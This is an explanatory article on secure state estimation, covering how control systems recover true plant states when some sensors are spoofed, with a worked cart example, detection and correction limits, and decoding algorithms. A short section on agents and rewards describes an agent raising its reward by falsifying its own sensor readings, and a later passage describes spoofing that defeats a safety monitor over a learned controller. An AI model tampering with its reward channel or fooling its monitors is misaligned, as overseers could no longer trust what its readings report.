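# Secure state estimation under sensor spoofing, and what it implies for AI reward channels

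## What is secure state estimation, and what problem does it solve?

Secure state estimation is the part of control theory that deals with recovering the true condition of a physical system when an adversary has falsified the readings of some of its sensors. Power grids, water networks, aircraft and cars all run under automatic controllers that act on sensor readings, so an attacker who can change those readings can steer the system without tampering with the controller. Researchers study when the sensors that have not been compromised, together with knowledge of the physics, are enough to determine the system's condition, and how to compute it.

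### A cart, its model and its sensors

In a feedback loop, sensors measure the plant, which is the physical system being controlled; a controller turns the measurements into commands; and actuators carry out the commands. Such loops are older than electronics. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Cardenas, 2021) dates one example, the steam governor, to 1788.

Take a motorised cart on a straight track, which should stop at the ten-metre mark. Its position alone does not settle what it will do next, since a cart at four metres may be standing still or rolling fast. Position and velocity together do settle it, once the motor's push is also known. These two numbers are the cart's state: the list of numbers that, with the inputs, fixes how the plant will behave next. The input u(t) is the acceleration that the motor supplies during second t. After one second the new position is the old position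 plus the velocity plus half the acceleration, and the new velocity is the old velocity plus the acceleration. Engineers write both rules as one line:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

Here x(t) is the state, and A and B are tables of coefficients. For the cart, A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and B holds the numbers ½ and 1. A second line describes the sensors:

y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)

The list y(t) holds p readings, one from each sensor. Each row of C records what one sensor measures, such as (1, 0) for a position sensor or (0, 1) for a speedometer. The last term, e(t), is the attack vector. It lists the false amount added to each sensor's reading, which is zero for every sensor that is not attacked. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) used this model in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, and the survey by Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026), *Sparsity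 in control problems*, still uses it with a different letter for the attack. Real plants are not linear, as Tabuada and Shoukry (2019) acknowledge in *Secure state-estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*. They explain that the first results borrowed linear tools from neighbouring fields, and that the ideas now extend, at least conceptually, to nonlinear systems.

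Suppose first that nobody is attacking. With the motor off, the cart's position sensor reads 4.0 metres and, one second later, 4.5 metres. The velocity must be 0.5 metres per second, so two readings are enough to determine the whole state. (With the motor on, the controller can subtract the effect of its own command.) A speedometer on the same cart would keep reading 0.5 wherever the cart had started, so no number of speed readings would reveal its position.

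This difference is called observability. A system is observable if its readings over time, with no sensor under attack, determine its state. To test this, we stack the rows of C, CA, CA² and so on, up to as many blocks as the state has numbers, and check whether the resulting equations have only one solution. The position sensor gives the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), which determine both unknowns. The speedometer gives (0, 1) twice, which leaves the position undetermined.

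An observer, or state estimator, is a program that does this calculation continuously. It runs a copy of the model beside the plant, predicts each reading, and corrects its estimate x̂ by some multiple of the error in the prediction:

x̂(t+1) = Ax̂(t) + Bu(t) + L(y(t) − Cx̂(t))

The bracketed term is the residual, the difference between the sensor readings and the model's predictions. The gain L sets how far a residual moves the estimate. The Kalman filter, the standard observer in engineering, derives L from the statistics of the noise. With Gaussian noise and no attack, the filter's mean squared error settles at the lowest level any estimator can achieve.

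### Noise, faults and attacks

Readings go wrong in three ways, and the difference lies in what an engineer may assume about the error.

Noise is the ordinary fluctuation in an instrument's readings. Engineers treat it either as random with a known distribution, usually with an average of zero, or as unknown but smaller than some bound. Random errors tend to cancel over many readings, and bounded errors cannot push the estimate far. A fault is an unintended failure, such as a stuck gauge or a broken wire. Its errors may be large, but nobody chose them to mislead the estimator, and separate devices usually fail independently.

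Sensor spoofing means deliberately making a sensor, or its link to the controller, report false values. An attacker can falsify several sensors together, choose the values using a model of the plant, and adjust them as the situation changes. *A systems and control perspective of CPS security* (Dibaji, Pirani and colleagues, 2019) classes spoofing as a deception attack, as opposed to disclosure attacks, which only eavesdrop, and disruption attacks, which block or delay a signal.

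Averaging sensor readings reduces noise, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who controls even one sensor. If the cart has three position sensors and the attacker adds 30 metres to one reading, the average moves by 10 metres. With p sensors, the attacker can shift the average by any chosen amount by adding p times that amount to one reading. Extra sensors therefore increase the false reading required but don't prevent the attack.

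A Kalman filter has the same weakness, because it computes its gain from the noise statistics and not from how trustworthy each sensor has proved. If the three position sensors are equally noisy, the filter's estimate depends only on the average of their readings. Suppose the attacker adds 0.3 metres to one sensor's reading after one second, 0.6 after two, 0.9 after three, and so on. The average then drifts by 0.1 metres per second, and the filter eventually overestimates the cart's speed by the same amount. After a hundred seconds the estimated position is off by about ten metres. By then the three sensors clearly disagree, but an ordinary Kalman filter has no step that uses the disagreement to discard one of them.

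The same mismatch shows up in navigation. *Secure Estimation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles against Adversarial Cyber Attacks* (2016) points out that the filter assumes independent Gaussian errors with zero mean, whereas a false satellite-positioning signal is often built to resemble a normal one or is a genuine signal captured elsewhere. A variant called the robust Kalman filter tolerates occasional extreme readings, but according to Shoukry and Tabuada's *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013), it had no known theoretical guarantee against a malicious attacker.

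Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation*, use a small example to show when majority voting among sensors works. Three sensors measure a single number that drifts at random, and an adversary controls one of them. If the sensors are noiseless, the two honest ones agree exactly and the majority gives the true value. With noise, the honest sensors also disagree with each other, so there is no exact majority. Mishra and colleagues instead provisionally assume that a pair of sensors is honest, then check over a long stretch of readings whether both scatter around the pair's own Kalman estimate no more than expected from the noise.

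Voting also needs sensors that measure the same quantity, so it can't check a speedometer against a position sensor. A model of the plant's dynamics makes that check possible, because the reported speed must match how fast the reported position changes. The main thing secure state estimation adds to plain redundancy is this use of the dynamics to compare readings of different quantities, taken at different times.

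Older safeguards rest on assumptions that an attacker can violate. Cardenas recalls much early confusion about whether fault tolerance and robust control were already enough. Both generally assume that failures are independent and non-malicious. Researchers showed that an attacker could get past the bad-data checks used in power grids by sending false readings that together described a plausible state of the grid. Fawzi and colleagues note that robust control also assumes bounded disturbances, which isn't a safe assumption about an adversary. They also object that classical fault detection usually keeps one residual signal for each way the system can fail. Covering every possible set of five spoofed sensors out of 20 would take 15,504 signals.

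Ordinary computer security does not solve this problem either. *Control-Theoretic Methods for Cyberphysical Security* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2015) observes that authentication and access control do not check whether measurements are compatible with the physical process, and are ineffective against an insider with legitimate access. Encryption does not help when the attacker deceives the sensor itself, because the measurement is already false before it is encrypted.

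### The usual threat model

A theory of defence has to limit the attacker somehow, and the standard model does so by assuming that at most s of the p sensors are under attack. The defender does not know which ones, and often knows only an upper bound on how many. An attacked sensor may report anything, including correct values for a while. The model sets no limit on the size of the false values and assumes no probability distribution or rule for how they change over time. Shoukry and Tabuada give an example with four sensors and four readings, in which the second and third sensors are attacked. The attack adds 2, 5, 6 and 10 to the second sensor's readings and 4, 8, 0 and 12 to the third's, and adds nothing to the other two.

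The problem has no solution without a limit on how many sensors the attacker can corrupt, because there are more unknowns than equations. Three sensors on the cart, read ten times, give 30 equations, but there are 32 unknowns, made up of the two numbers of the starting state and 30 possible false amounts. A fourth sensor makes it 40 equations and 42 unknowns. Ballotta and colleagues stress that adding sensors or recording for longer never provides enough equations, since each new reading also adds a possible false amount. If the attacker is limited to s of the p sensors, the false amounts are zero throughout for at least p − s sensors, although the defender does not know which ones. How large s may be depends on the plant, but it must always be less than half the number of sensors. Ballotta and colleagues call sparsity, meaning that only some sensors are corrupted, the only practical assumption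 about the attack, and justify it by the attacker's limited resources and the wide physical spread of large systems.

The model also assumes that the set of attacked sensors stays fixed while the estimator works. Fawzi and colleagues give two reasons. Gaining control of a sensor takes much longer than the seconds or fractions of a second over which the estimator works. And an attacker who changed the set at every step while keeping it the same size would have to keep giving up sensors already captured, which makes little sense. Tabuada and Shoukry add that the model applies whether the attacker has taken over the sensor or the link from it, since the mathematics depends only on the false number that arrives.

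Mishra and colleagues assume an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows the matrices A and C and the statistics of the noise, and lacks only knowledge of future noise. In *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012) rank attackers by what they know of the system model, what data they can read and what they can alter. A replay attack, which records normal readings and plays them back later, needs no knowledge of the model, while a covert attack, which cancels its own traces in the readings, needs full knowledge. They complain that most work had concentrated on attackers with large resources and neglected weaker ones. Still, the strong attacker is the right one to assume for a guarantee, because a defence that works against an attacker with full knowledge also works against one who knows less.

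Under these assumptions, the problem is to find the state from A, B, C, the inputs and a series of sensor readings. The answer must be correct for every possible starting state and every attack on at most s sensors. Finding the starting state is enough, because the model and the inputs then determine the present one. When the sensors are also noisy, the state can't be recovered exactly, so the aim is an estimate with a guaranteed limit on its error.

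### Where the field came from

Secure state estimation draws on control theory and on error correction over the real numbers. In control theory, Rudolf Kálmán introduced observability around 1960, and fault detection, which contributed the residual, had been studied for decades before anyone applied it to attackers. Error correction over the real numbers developed alongside compressed sensing in the mid-2000s. A sender turns a message into a longer list of real numbers, an adversary changes some entries by any amount, and the receiver recovers the message if the list has enough redundancy. In secure state estimation, the plant's state is the message, the readings over time are the list, and the attack vector is the corruption. Fawzi and colleagues point to one important difference, which is that a control engineer has to work with the plant as it is, while a coding theorist can choose the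 code.

The term "cyber-physical system", for machinery under networked computer control, dates from 2006, and Cardenas dates the first position papers on the security of such systems to between 2006 and 2009. Papers on false data in power grids and on replayed sensor readings began appearing in 2009. The discovery in 2010 of Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges while their sensors seemed to show normal operation, drew many more researchers to the field. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi released their preprint in 2012. Shoukry and Tabuada released theirs in 2013 and published the journal version in 2016. Mishra and colleagues extended the theory to Gaussian noise in 2015.

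### Agents, rewards and specifications

Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, has the same kind of feedback loop. A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that repeatedly takes in an observation, chooses an action and receives a number. Training adjusts the program to increase the total of those numbers. An agent could drive the cart, with y(t) as its observation and u(t) as its action.

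That number is the reward, and it stands in for what the designer wants. For the cart, it might be the negative of the distance to the ten-metre mark.

The reward channel is everything between what really happened and the reward number the agent receives. On the cart, it includes the position sensor, its cable and the code that computes the distance. For a program that writes software, it might include the tests that grade the result.

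A specification is a precise statement of required behaviour, for instance that the cart reaches the ten-metre mark within thirty seconds and never exceeds two metres per second. In practice, a computer checks the specification against an observation trace, the recorded sequence of sensor readings, so spoofed readings can satisfy it even if the cart has not moved.

An agent that can affect its own sensors can therefore raise its reward by changing e(t) instead of x(t), and if both changes produce the same readings, training reinforces them equally. Anyone who relies on that reward has the control engineer's problem of working out what happened from readings that may be partly false.

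## How many spoofed sensors can an estimator tolerate?

No estimator can guarantee the right state when an attacker controls half or more of its sensors, and on many plants the limit is lower. An engineer can calculate the exact limit from the plant's dynamics matrix A and measurement matrix C before any attack happens.

### Two states that fit the same readings

With the effect of known inputs subtracted, the plant's state follows x(t+1) = Ax(t). An unspoofed sensor's T readings are its own entries of Cx(0), CAx(0), CA²x(0), and so on. Fawzi and colleagues call s attacks correctable after T steps if some decoder (any procedure that turns readings into an estimate) always returns the right x(0) when at most s sensors are spoofed.

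Whether such a decoder exists depends on how well the sensors tell states apart. Take two possible starting states that differ by z. Since the plant is linear, an honest sensor's readings for the two states differ by its entries of Cz, CAz, …, CA^(T−1)z. If any of those entries is nonzero, the sensor responds to z, and its honest record would separate the two states. If they are all zero, its record is the same for both. Fawzi and colleagues proved that s attacks are correctable after T steps if and only if, for every nonzero z,

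|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)z)| > 2s

where supp lists the sensors whose entries are nonzero. In words, more than 2s sensors must respond to every possible difference between two states.

To see why 2s responses are too few, suppose that at most 2s sensors respond to some nonzero z. Split them into two groups, G and H, with at most s sensors in each, and compare two situations.

- The plant starts at 0. The attacker spoofs group G, making each of its sensors report what it would honestly report if the plant had started at z. All other sensors honestly report zero.
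- The plant starts at z. The attacker spoofs group H, making its sensors report zero. Group G honestly reports its response to z, and the remaining sensors honestly report zero because they don't respond to z.

The readings are identical in the two situations. Any decoder, however much computing power it has, must therefore give the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in at least one of them.

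The other half of the proof shows that the condition is sufficient. Suppose two different starting states could each produce the same readings, with at most s spoofed sensors in each case. At most 2s sensors are spoofed in either case. The rest are unspoofed in both cases and give the same readings, so they don't respond to the difference between the states. That leaves at most 2s sensors that do respond, which the condition rules out. So only one state fits the readings with s or fewer spoofed sensors, and a decoder can find it by looking for the state that requires the fewest. Subtracting that state's predicted readings from the actual ones gives the attack vector, which also identifies the spoofed sensors.

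When s is zero, the condition requires that for each z, at least one sensor responds, which is ordinary observability. Since no more than p sensors can respond, 2s must be smaller than p. An estimator can therefore tolerate at most one spoofed sensor out of three or four, and at most two out of five or six.

### Removing sensors

Shoukry and Tabuada state the same limit in a form that is easier to check. They call a system s-sparse observable if it remains observable after any s sensors are removed, and prove that an estimator can recover the state despite s spoofed sensors exactly when the system is 2s-sparse observable. This is equivalent to the first condition. If at most 2s sensors respond to some z, removing them makes the system unobservable. Conversely, if removing some set of 2s sensors makes the system unobservable, then only sensors in that set respond to some z.

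The number is 2s, even though the attacker controls only s sensors, because the defender has to choose between two explanations of the readings. Each explanation involves a different set of s spoofed sensors, so only the sensors outside both sets can show which explanation is correct.

Fawzi's version of the condition must hold for infinitely many values of z, whereas sparse observability can be checked with a finite number of tests. With five sensors and s = 1, it takes ten tests, one for each pair of sensors to remove, although the number grows quickly as sensors are added. Sparse observability also shows why s must be less than p/2. If s were p/2, the system would have to remain observable with all p sensors removed, which is impossible. An attacker who controls half the sensors can make them report the readings a different state would have produced, while the other half report the true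 state's readings. The estimator can't tell which state is true, because it would receive the same readings if the two states and the two halves were swapped. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, a 2025 review, still treats 2s-sparse observability as the fundamental limit.

### Noticing an attack and undoing it

Error-correcting codes obey a rule of the same form. Suppose a sender transmits every bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver who gets 010 can correct it to 000, provided that at most one bit has changed. If two bits may have changed, the original could also have been 111, and the receiver can tell only that an error occurred. In general, if valid messages differ from each other in at least d places, a receiver can detect up to d − 1 errors, or correct any number below d/2.

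*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) applies the idea of error-correcting codes to sensors, treating each sensor's whole record as a single symbol and the p records together as the message. Let θ be the largest number such that the system stays observable after any θ sensors are removed. Any two different states then produce records that differ at θ + 1 or more sensors, so the estimator can detect attacks on up to θ sensors and correct attacks on fewer than (θ + 1)/2.

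Their example has five sensors, two of them spoofed, and θ = 3. Two states give the same record at the first sensor and different records at the other four. The second and third sensors report what the first state would produce, and the fourth and fifth report what the second state would, so either pair could be the spoofed one. The argument doesn't use linearity, so it also holds for nonlinear plants without noise.

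An attack goes undetected only if the readings exactly match what an unattacked plant would have produced from a different starting state. To achieve this, the attacker must falsify every sensor that responds to the difference z between the true state and the pretended one. If every nonzero z affects more than s sensors, an attacker who controls only s can't do it. This condition is called s-sparse observability, and it means the plant stays observable after losing any s sensors, half as many as recovery requires. *On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018) calls the property redundant observability and proves both thresholds. Some designs require only the detection threshold, such as the one in *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025), which aims to detect attacks while working on encrypted readings.

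### Five sensors on a cart

If the cart from the previous section has three position sensors and two speedometers, the matrix A stays the same, and C has the row (1, 0) three times and the row (0, 1) twice. With five sensors, "fewer than half" would suggest that the estimator can tolerate two spoofed ones.

Let z be a difference of a metres in position and b metres per second in velocity. Each position sensor's entries are a and then a + b, and each speedometer's are b both times. If b is not zero, all five sensors respond, because a and a + b can't both be zero. If b is zero and a is not, only the three position sensors respond. The smallest number of responses is therefore three, which is more than 2 × 1 but not more than 2 × 2, so the cart tolerates one spoofed sensor.

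Removing sensors gives the same result. Removing any two leaves at least one position sensor, which is enough to determine the whole state. But removing all three position sensors leaves only speedometers, which can't determine the cart's position. So the system is 2-sparse observable but not 3-sparse observable.

Suppose the cart starts at 4.0 metres, rolling at 0.5 metres per second with the motor off, and the attacker adds d = 3 metres to one or more position sensors. Each sensor's cell gives its readings at the start and one second later.

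| Spoofed sensors | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Speedometers | Explanation with the fewest spoofed sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0, 4.5 | 4.0, 4.5 | 4.0, 4.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | Start at 4.0 m, none spoofed: right |
| Position 1 | 7.0, 7.5 | 4.0, 4.5 | 4.0, 4.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | Start at 4.0 m, one spoofed: right |
| Positions 1 and 2 | 7.0, 7.5 | 7.0, 7.5 | 4.0, 4.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | Start at 7.0 m, one spoofed: wrong |
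| All three positions | 7.0, 7.5 | 7.0, 7.5 | 7.0, 7.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | Start at 7.0 m, none spoofed: wrong |

With two spoofed position sensors, the estimator can detect that something is wrong, since no single state accounts for all five records. But the simplest explanation is that only the honest position sensor is spoofed, which puts the cart three metres from where it is. This happens even though three of the five sensors are honest, because two of those three are speedometers, which give the same readings wherever the cart started. With all three position sensors offset, the records no longer disagree, and the attack is undetectable.

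An operator therefore has to choose how to use the redundancy. If at most one sensor can be spoofed, the estimator can safely correct it and continue. If two might be spoofed, the only safe response to a disagreement is to stop, because the readings in the third row could also come from a cart at 7.0 metres with one spoofed sensor.

The guaranteed tolerance of one spoofed sensor assumes the attacker makes the worst choice for the estimator. Of the ten possible pairs among the five sensors, only the three pairs of position sensors defeat it. If the attacker spoofs both speedometers, or one speedometer and one position sensor, any false explanation requires at least three spoofed sensors, so an estimator that picks the explanation with the fewest spoofed sensors still finds the true state.

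Replacing both speedometers with position sensors raises the number of spoofed sensors the estimator can tolerate to two, because all five sensors then respond to every nonzero z, and five is more than 2 × 2.

### More sensors and longer records

The cart also shows that the number of sensors alone is a poor guide to how many spoofed sensors an estimator can tolerate. Adding a hundred speedometers to the original five sensors leaves the tolerance at one, since still only three sensors respond to a shift in position. An attacker who controls two of those three can mislead the estimator even if the other 103 sensors are accurate.

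Longer records help up to a point. From a single reading per sensor, the cart can't tolerate any attack, because only the two speedometers respond to a change in speed, and if they disagree nothing breaks the tie. A second reading lets the position sensors break it, by showing how far the cart has moved. A third adds nothing. For this cart, A² = 2A − I, where I is the identity matrix, so an honest sensor's third reading is always twice its second minus its first. The same happens on every plant once T equals n, the number of entries in the state, because the Cayley–Hamilton theorem makes every later power of A a combination of the first n. (With noisy sensors, further readings are still useful for averaging.)

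All of this assumes a bound on the attack. Without one, the attacker can add a different error to every reading, so every starting state remains possible no matter how many readings there are.

The equal shift that defeats the cart's estimator also arises in more realistic plants. Lee and colleagues simulate three rotating masses joined by springs, with three sensors for the masses' angles and two for the differences between neighbouring angles. Turning all three masses by the same amount changes only the first three readings, so an estimator with five sensors again tolerates only one attacked sensor. Fawzi and colleagues use a standard test model of a power grid with 35 sensors. Of these, 34 measure power injections and flows, which depend on differences between angles, so they don't respond when every angle shifts equally. Only the remaining sensor, which measures one generator's rotor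 angle, does. The estimator therefore tolerates no attacked sensors, rather than the 17 that "fewer than half" would allow, because an attack on that one sensor can be undetectable. In their simulations, Fawzi and colleagues did not allow the attacker to touch it.

Lee and colleagues also give a quick way to find such weak spots. They count the sensors that respond to each eigenvector of A, which is a state that the dynamics only rescale from one step to the next. The smallest count is the number of sensors that the smallest undetectable attack needs. The cart's only eigenvectors are pure shifts in position, and three sensors respond to them.

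Fawzi and colleagues show that changing the system's dynamics can raise the tolerance without adding sensors. Suppose a local controller with secure wiring steers the cart back towards the ten-metre mark, while a remote supervisor reads the five sensors over a link that an attacker can reach. A cart three metres further from the mark would then move differently, so the supervisor could infer its position from its speed. For all but a few settings of the local controller, any difference between two states affects every sensor's readings, and the supervisor can tolerate two spoofed sensors instead of one.

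### Weak responses

Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all pairs of matrices A and C reach the highest possible tolerance, and that matrices with randomly drawn entries do so with probability one. The weak spots still matter because the entries for a real sensor aren't drawn at random. A speedometer's row is (0, 1) for a physical reason, and its zero is exactly the kind of special value that "almost all" excludes.

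Replacing that zero with a small nonzero number doesn't help much in practice. Suppose each speedometer's reading rises by one millimetre per second for every metre of position, so that its row is (0.001, 1). All five sensors now respond to every z, and the formal tolerance rises to two. But a false shift of three metres would change an unspoofed speedometer's reading by only three millimetres per second, which ordinary noise could hide. If only one such speedometer were left and the estimator used two of its readings, an error of one millimetre per second in the second reading would move the position estimate by a kilometre.

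Lee and colleagues generalize this point. For noise with a known bound, they construct an estimator whose error is at most a constant times that bound. The constant grows without limit as the weakest group of p − 2s sensors gets closer to losing observability. An engineer therefore needs to know both how many sensors respond and how strongly they respond.

Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, found the same fragility in a model of a mobile-phone network. An error of less than one per cent in the model changed the computed tolerance by a factor of three, but changed a measure of how strongly the sensors responded by only about one per cent. A tolerance computed from fitted data means little unless the engineer also states the minimum sensor response that was counted.

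### When part of the state is enough

An estimator can sometimes tolerate more spoofed sensors if it needs only part of the state. Al-Eryani studies a safety monitor that watches an untrusted learned controller and switches to a verified fallback when the plant nears the edge of a safe region. The monitor needs only the quantities that define the region, so the requirement that more than 2s sensors respond applies only to differences z that change one of those quantities. In the phone-network model, this raised the tolerance from one spoofed sensor to two when the safety condition concerned outages in each cell, and to three when it concerned the total load.

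The cart behaves the same way. If the monitor only has to enforce a speed limit, shifts in position no longer matter. All five sensors respond to any difference in speed, so the monitor tolerates two spoofed sensors, even if they are the two position sensors that caused the full estimator to fail.

An attacker who spoofs more sensors than the estimator can tolerate can make a safe course of events and an unsafe one produce the same readings. Any monitor that relies on those readings must then either interrupt the safe one or miss the unsafe one. Al-Eryani points out that noise doesn't weaken this half of the result, because the readings match exactly at any noise level.

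A controller usually can't steer the plant well without knowing its state. Suppose two carts are three metres apart and an attacker makes their sensor readings identical. The controller sends both the same commands, so they stay three metres apart and can't both stop at the ten-metre mark. Fawzi and colleagues prove more generally that if a controller brings the state to its target quickly enough despite any attack on s sensors, then s attacks are correctable. "Quickly enough" means faster than every natural motion of the plant would die away by itself. The theorem requires this speed because a plant that settles without help needs no sensors.

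### Constant offsets

The false amounts in the cart example never change, but whether that makes them easier to find depends on the plant. Ballotta and colleagues treat a constant attack as extra entries in the state that stay the same from one step to the next, and ask whether the enlarged system is observable.

For some plants, an estimator can recover the true state however many sensors are spoofed, if each spoofed sensor is off by an unknown constant. Suppose a tank of warm water cools so that its temperature above the room's halves every hour, and its only thermometer has such an offset. The thermometer reads 46 degrees above room temperature and, an hour later, 26. The offset didn't change, so the 20-degree drop is half the water's original excess over room temperature. The water therefore started 40 degrees above the room, and the offset is 6 degrees.

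This method fails when A has the eigenvalue 1. There is then some nonzero z with Az = z, so a difference of z between two states never changes. Adding z to the state and subtracting Cz from the constant attack leaves every reading unchanged, no matter how long the sensors are recorded. The cart has this eigenvalue because a shift in position persists. Power-grid models have it too, as do networks of agents that repeatedly average their values with their neighbours'. On such plants the estimator still needs a limit on how many sensors are spoofed. On the cart, knowing that the offsets are constant doesn't raise the tolerance above one sensor, since the attack on two position sensors was already constant.

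### When the attacker also controls actuators

So far the estimator has known the input u(t), but an attacker with access to the actuators can make the motor deviate from the controller's command. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) allows false values on up to r inputs and s sensors.

Their condition uses strong observability, which means that the readings determine the starting state even when the inputs are unknown. They prove that an estimator can recover the state, possibly with some delay, if and only if the system remains strongly observable whichever 2r inputs are unknown and whichever 2s sensors are removed. (If there are fewer than 2r inputs, all of them count as unknown.) Both numbers double, as before, because two competing explanations of the readings can involve different sets of r attacked inputs and s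 attacked sensors. With r = 0, the condition reduces to 2s-sparse observability.

The number of false sensors must still be below half, but the number of false inputs has no such limit. On some plants, the estimator can recover the state even if the attacker controls every actuator. The cart is one of these plants if none of its sensors are spoofed, because a position sensor and a speedometer together measure the state directly, whatever the motor is doing.

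Adding one false sensor changes this. Suppose the cart is at 4.0 metres and moving at 0.5 metres per second, and the attacker makes the motor accelerate it by −1 metre per second squared for one second, then by +1 for the next, and so on. The cart rocks back and forth but is at the four-metre mark whenever the sensors take a reading, so all three position sensors report 4.0. Both speedometers should report 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and so on, but the attacker makes one of them report zero. A stationary cart whose motor is not under attack would produce the same readings if the other speedometer were the false one. An attack on the motor therefore removes the cart's tolerance of one false sensor.

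It also reverses the case for replacing the speedometers. With five position sensors, the estimator can tolerate two false readings if the attacker doesn't control the motor. If the attacker does, the estimator can't distinguish a rocking cart from a stationary one, even when all five readings are correct. To tolerate an attacker who controls the motor and one sensor, the cart must have at least one sensor of each kind left after losing any two, which requires three position sensors and three speedometers.

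## How is the true state computed, and at what cost?

If a plant stays observable after losing any 2s sensors, only one state is consistent with the readings when at most s sensors are spoofed. The estimator still has to find that state even though the set of spoofed sensors is unknown. Some methods always find it but can take impractically long, while faster methods can miss it.

### Searching through sets of sensors

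The most direct method tries every set of p − s sensors in turn. For each set, the estimator looks for a state that fits all the set's readings. If there is none, the set contains a spoofed sensor, and the estimator moves on. If there is one, it is the true state, even if the set includes spoofed sensors, because at least p − 2s of the set's sensors are unspoofed and their readings alone determine the state.

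This search always succeeds when recovery is possible, but the number of sets grows quickly. Five sensors with one spoofed give five sets to try. A power grid with 35 sensors, 12 of them spoofed, gives about 834 million. The decoder described earlier, which picks the explanation with the fewest spoofed sensors, doesn't need to know s. Fawzi and colleagues prove that no other decoder can correct more attacks, but its search takes just as much computation.

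Mishra and colleagues shorten the search with satisfiability modulo theories, a technique that pairs a solver for true-or-false logic with a checker for arithmetic. The solver proposes a list of spoofed sensors, and the checker tests whether a single state fits the readings from all the others. If none does, the checker identifies a small group of sensors whose readings conflict, and every later list must include at least one of them.

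Suppose an attacker adds three metres to the first position sensor's reading on the five-sensor cart, and the estimator assumes that at most one sensor is spoofed. The solver first proposes that all five are unspoofed, and the checker finds that positions 1 and 2 conflict. The solver then proposes that position 2 is spoofed, and the checker finds that positions 1 and 3 conflict. Only position 1 can account for both conflicts, so the solver's third proposal, that position 1 is spoofed, is correct. With many sensors, this method can be much faster than a full search, because one conflicting pair rules out every proposal that treats both sensors as unspoofed. The answer is as reliable as that of the full search, but in the worst case the solver may still have to try a huge number of proposals.

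### Why some plants are hard

In *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem*, Mao, Mitra and colleagues (2021) prove that recovering the state is NP-hard. No method can therefore do it in polynomial time on every plant unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof uses a plant whose state never changes, so later readings add no information. Finding the fewest spoofed sensors that could explain the readings then amounts to finding the solution with the most zeros to a set of linear equations, which was already known to be NP-hard.

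Working out how many spoofed sensors a plant tolerates is also hard. You can show that a plant is not 2s-sparse observable by naming 2s sensors whose loss makes it unobservable. Nobody knows a similarly short way to prove that a plant is 2s-sparse observable. Mao and colleagues show that checking this property is coNP-complete, which makes a fast general method just as unlikely.

The state of many plants is nevertheless easy to compute. Mao and colleagues split the state into parts, one for each eigenvalue of A. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the dynamics rescale an eigenvector at each step. A sensor observes an eigenvalue if its honest readings alone would reveal the matching part of the state. If at least 2s + 1 sensors observe each eigenvalue, the estimator can compute the matching part from each of those sensors separately and take a majority vote. The vote is correct because at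 least s + 1 of the answers come from honest sensors and agree. Computation time grows only polynomially with the size of the plant.

The cart is one of these plants. The estimator can compute both position and speed from two readings of any one position sensor, so it doesn't need the speedometers. If one of the three position sensors is spoofed, the answers from the other two still agree.

The problem can be hard when several parts of the state follow the same dynamics. For example, a cart might move anywhere on a floor, with the same dynamics east–west as north–south, while each sensor measures the cart's position along a different compass bearing. No sensor can locate the cart alone, and no two measure the same quantity, so the estimator can't take a majority vote of their readings. It has to combine sensors before it can compare them. With two axes, it can combine them in pairs, and the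 search is short. If k parts of the state share their dynamics, it may need groups of k sensors, and the number of groups can grow exponentially as k and the number of sensors increase together.

When each eigenvalue has only one independent eigenvector, this blending can't happen. For such systems, Mao and colleagues prove that the vote works whenever recovery is possible and that the tolerance is quick to compute. Matrices with random entries almost always have this property, but those describing machines built from identical parts often don't.

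In a single plant, some parts of the state can be easy to recover and others hard. Mao and colleagues give an example with a state of four numbers and four sensors, one of which may be spoofed. The estimator can recover one part of the state by voting and a second only by combining sensors, and it can't recover the third at all. Splitting the state into parts first saves computation, because only the hard parts need the slow search.

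### Replacing the count with a sum

Fawzi and colleagues avoid the search by changing what the estimator minimises. For a candidate starting state x, let rᵢ(x) be the list of differences between sensor i's T readings and the readings that x predicts. The exact decoder minimises the number of sensors for which rᵢ(x) is not zero. Their faster decoder minimises the total size of these lists:

‖r₁(x)‖ + ‖r₂(x)‖ + … + ‖r_p(x)‖

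This problem is convex, so it has no false minima and standard software solves it efficiently. Minimizing the sum is also much less sensitive to large errors than taking an average. If three sensors measure one fixed number and report 4, 4 and 7, the sum is smallest at 4, while the average is 5.

The price is a stricter condition for success. Let gᵢ(z) be the change in sensor i's honest readings when the starting state changes by z. The convex decoder corrects every attack on s sensors if and only if, for every nonzero z and every set K of s sensors,

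Σ ‖gᵢ(z)‖ over sensors in K < Σ ‖gᵢ(z)‖ over sensors outside K

The exact decoder requires only that enough sensors respond, even weakly. The convex decoder also needs the response spread out, so that no s sensors account for half or more of it.

The cart meets this condition for one spoofed sensor if all its position sensors report in metres. Suppose instead that the first reports in millimetres, the cart starts at 4.0 metres, and the attacker adds 3,000 to that sensor's readings. Attributing the discrepancy to the first sensor adds 3,000 per reading to the total error that the convex decoder minimises, while attributing it to the two honest position sensors adds only 3 per reading for each. The convex decoder therefore puts the cart at 7.0 metres, although the exact decoder would still get it right.

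Converting the units fixes that case but not all others. Suppose six sensors measure a fixed point on a plane along directions 30 degrees apart. At least five respond to any movement of the point, so the exact decoder can correct for two spoofed sensors. No choice of units gives the convex decoder the same guarantee.

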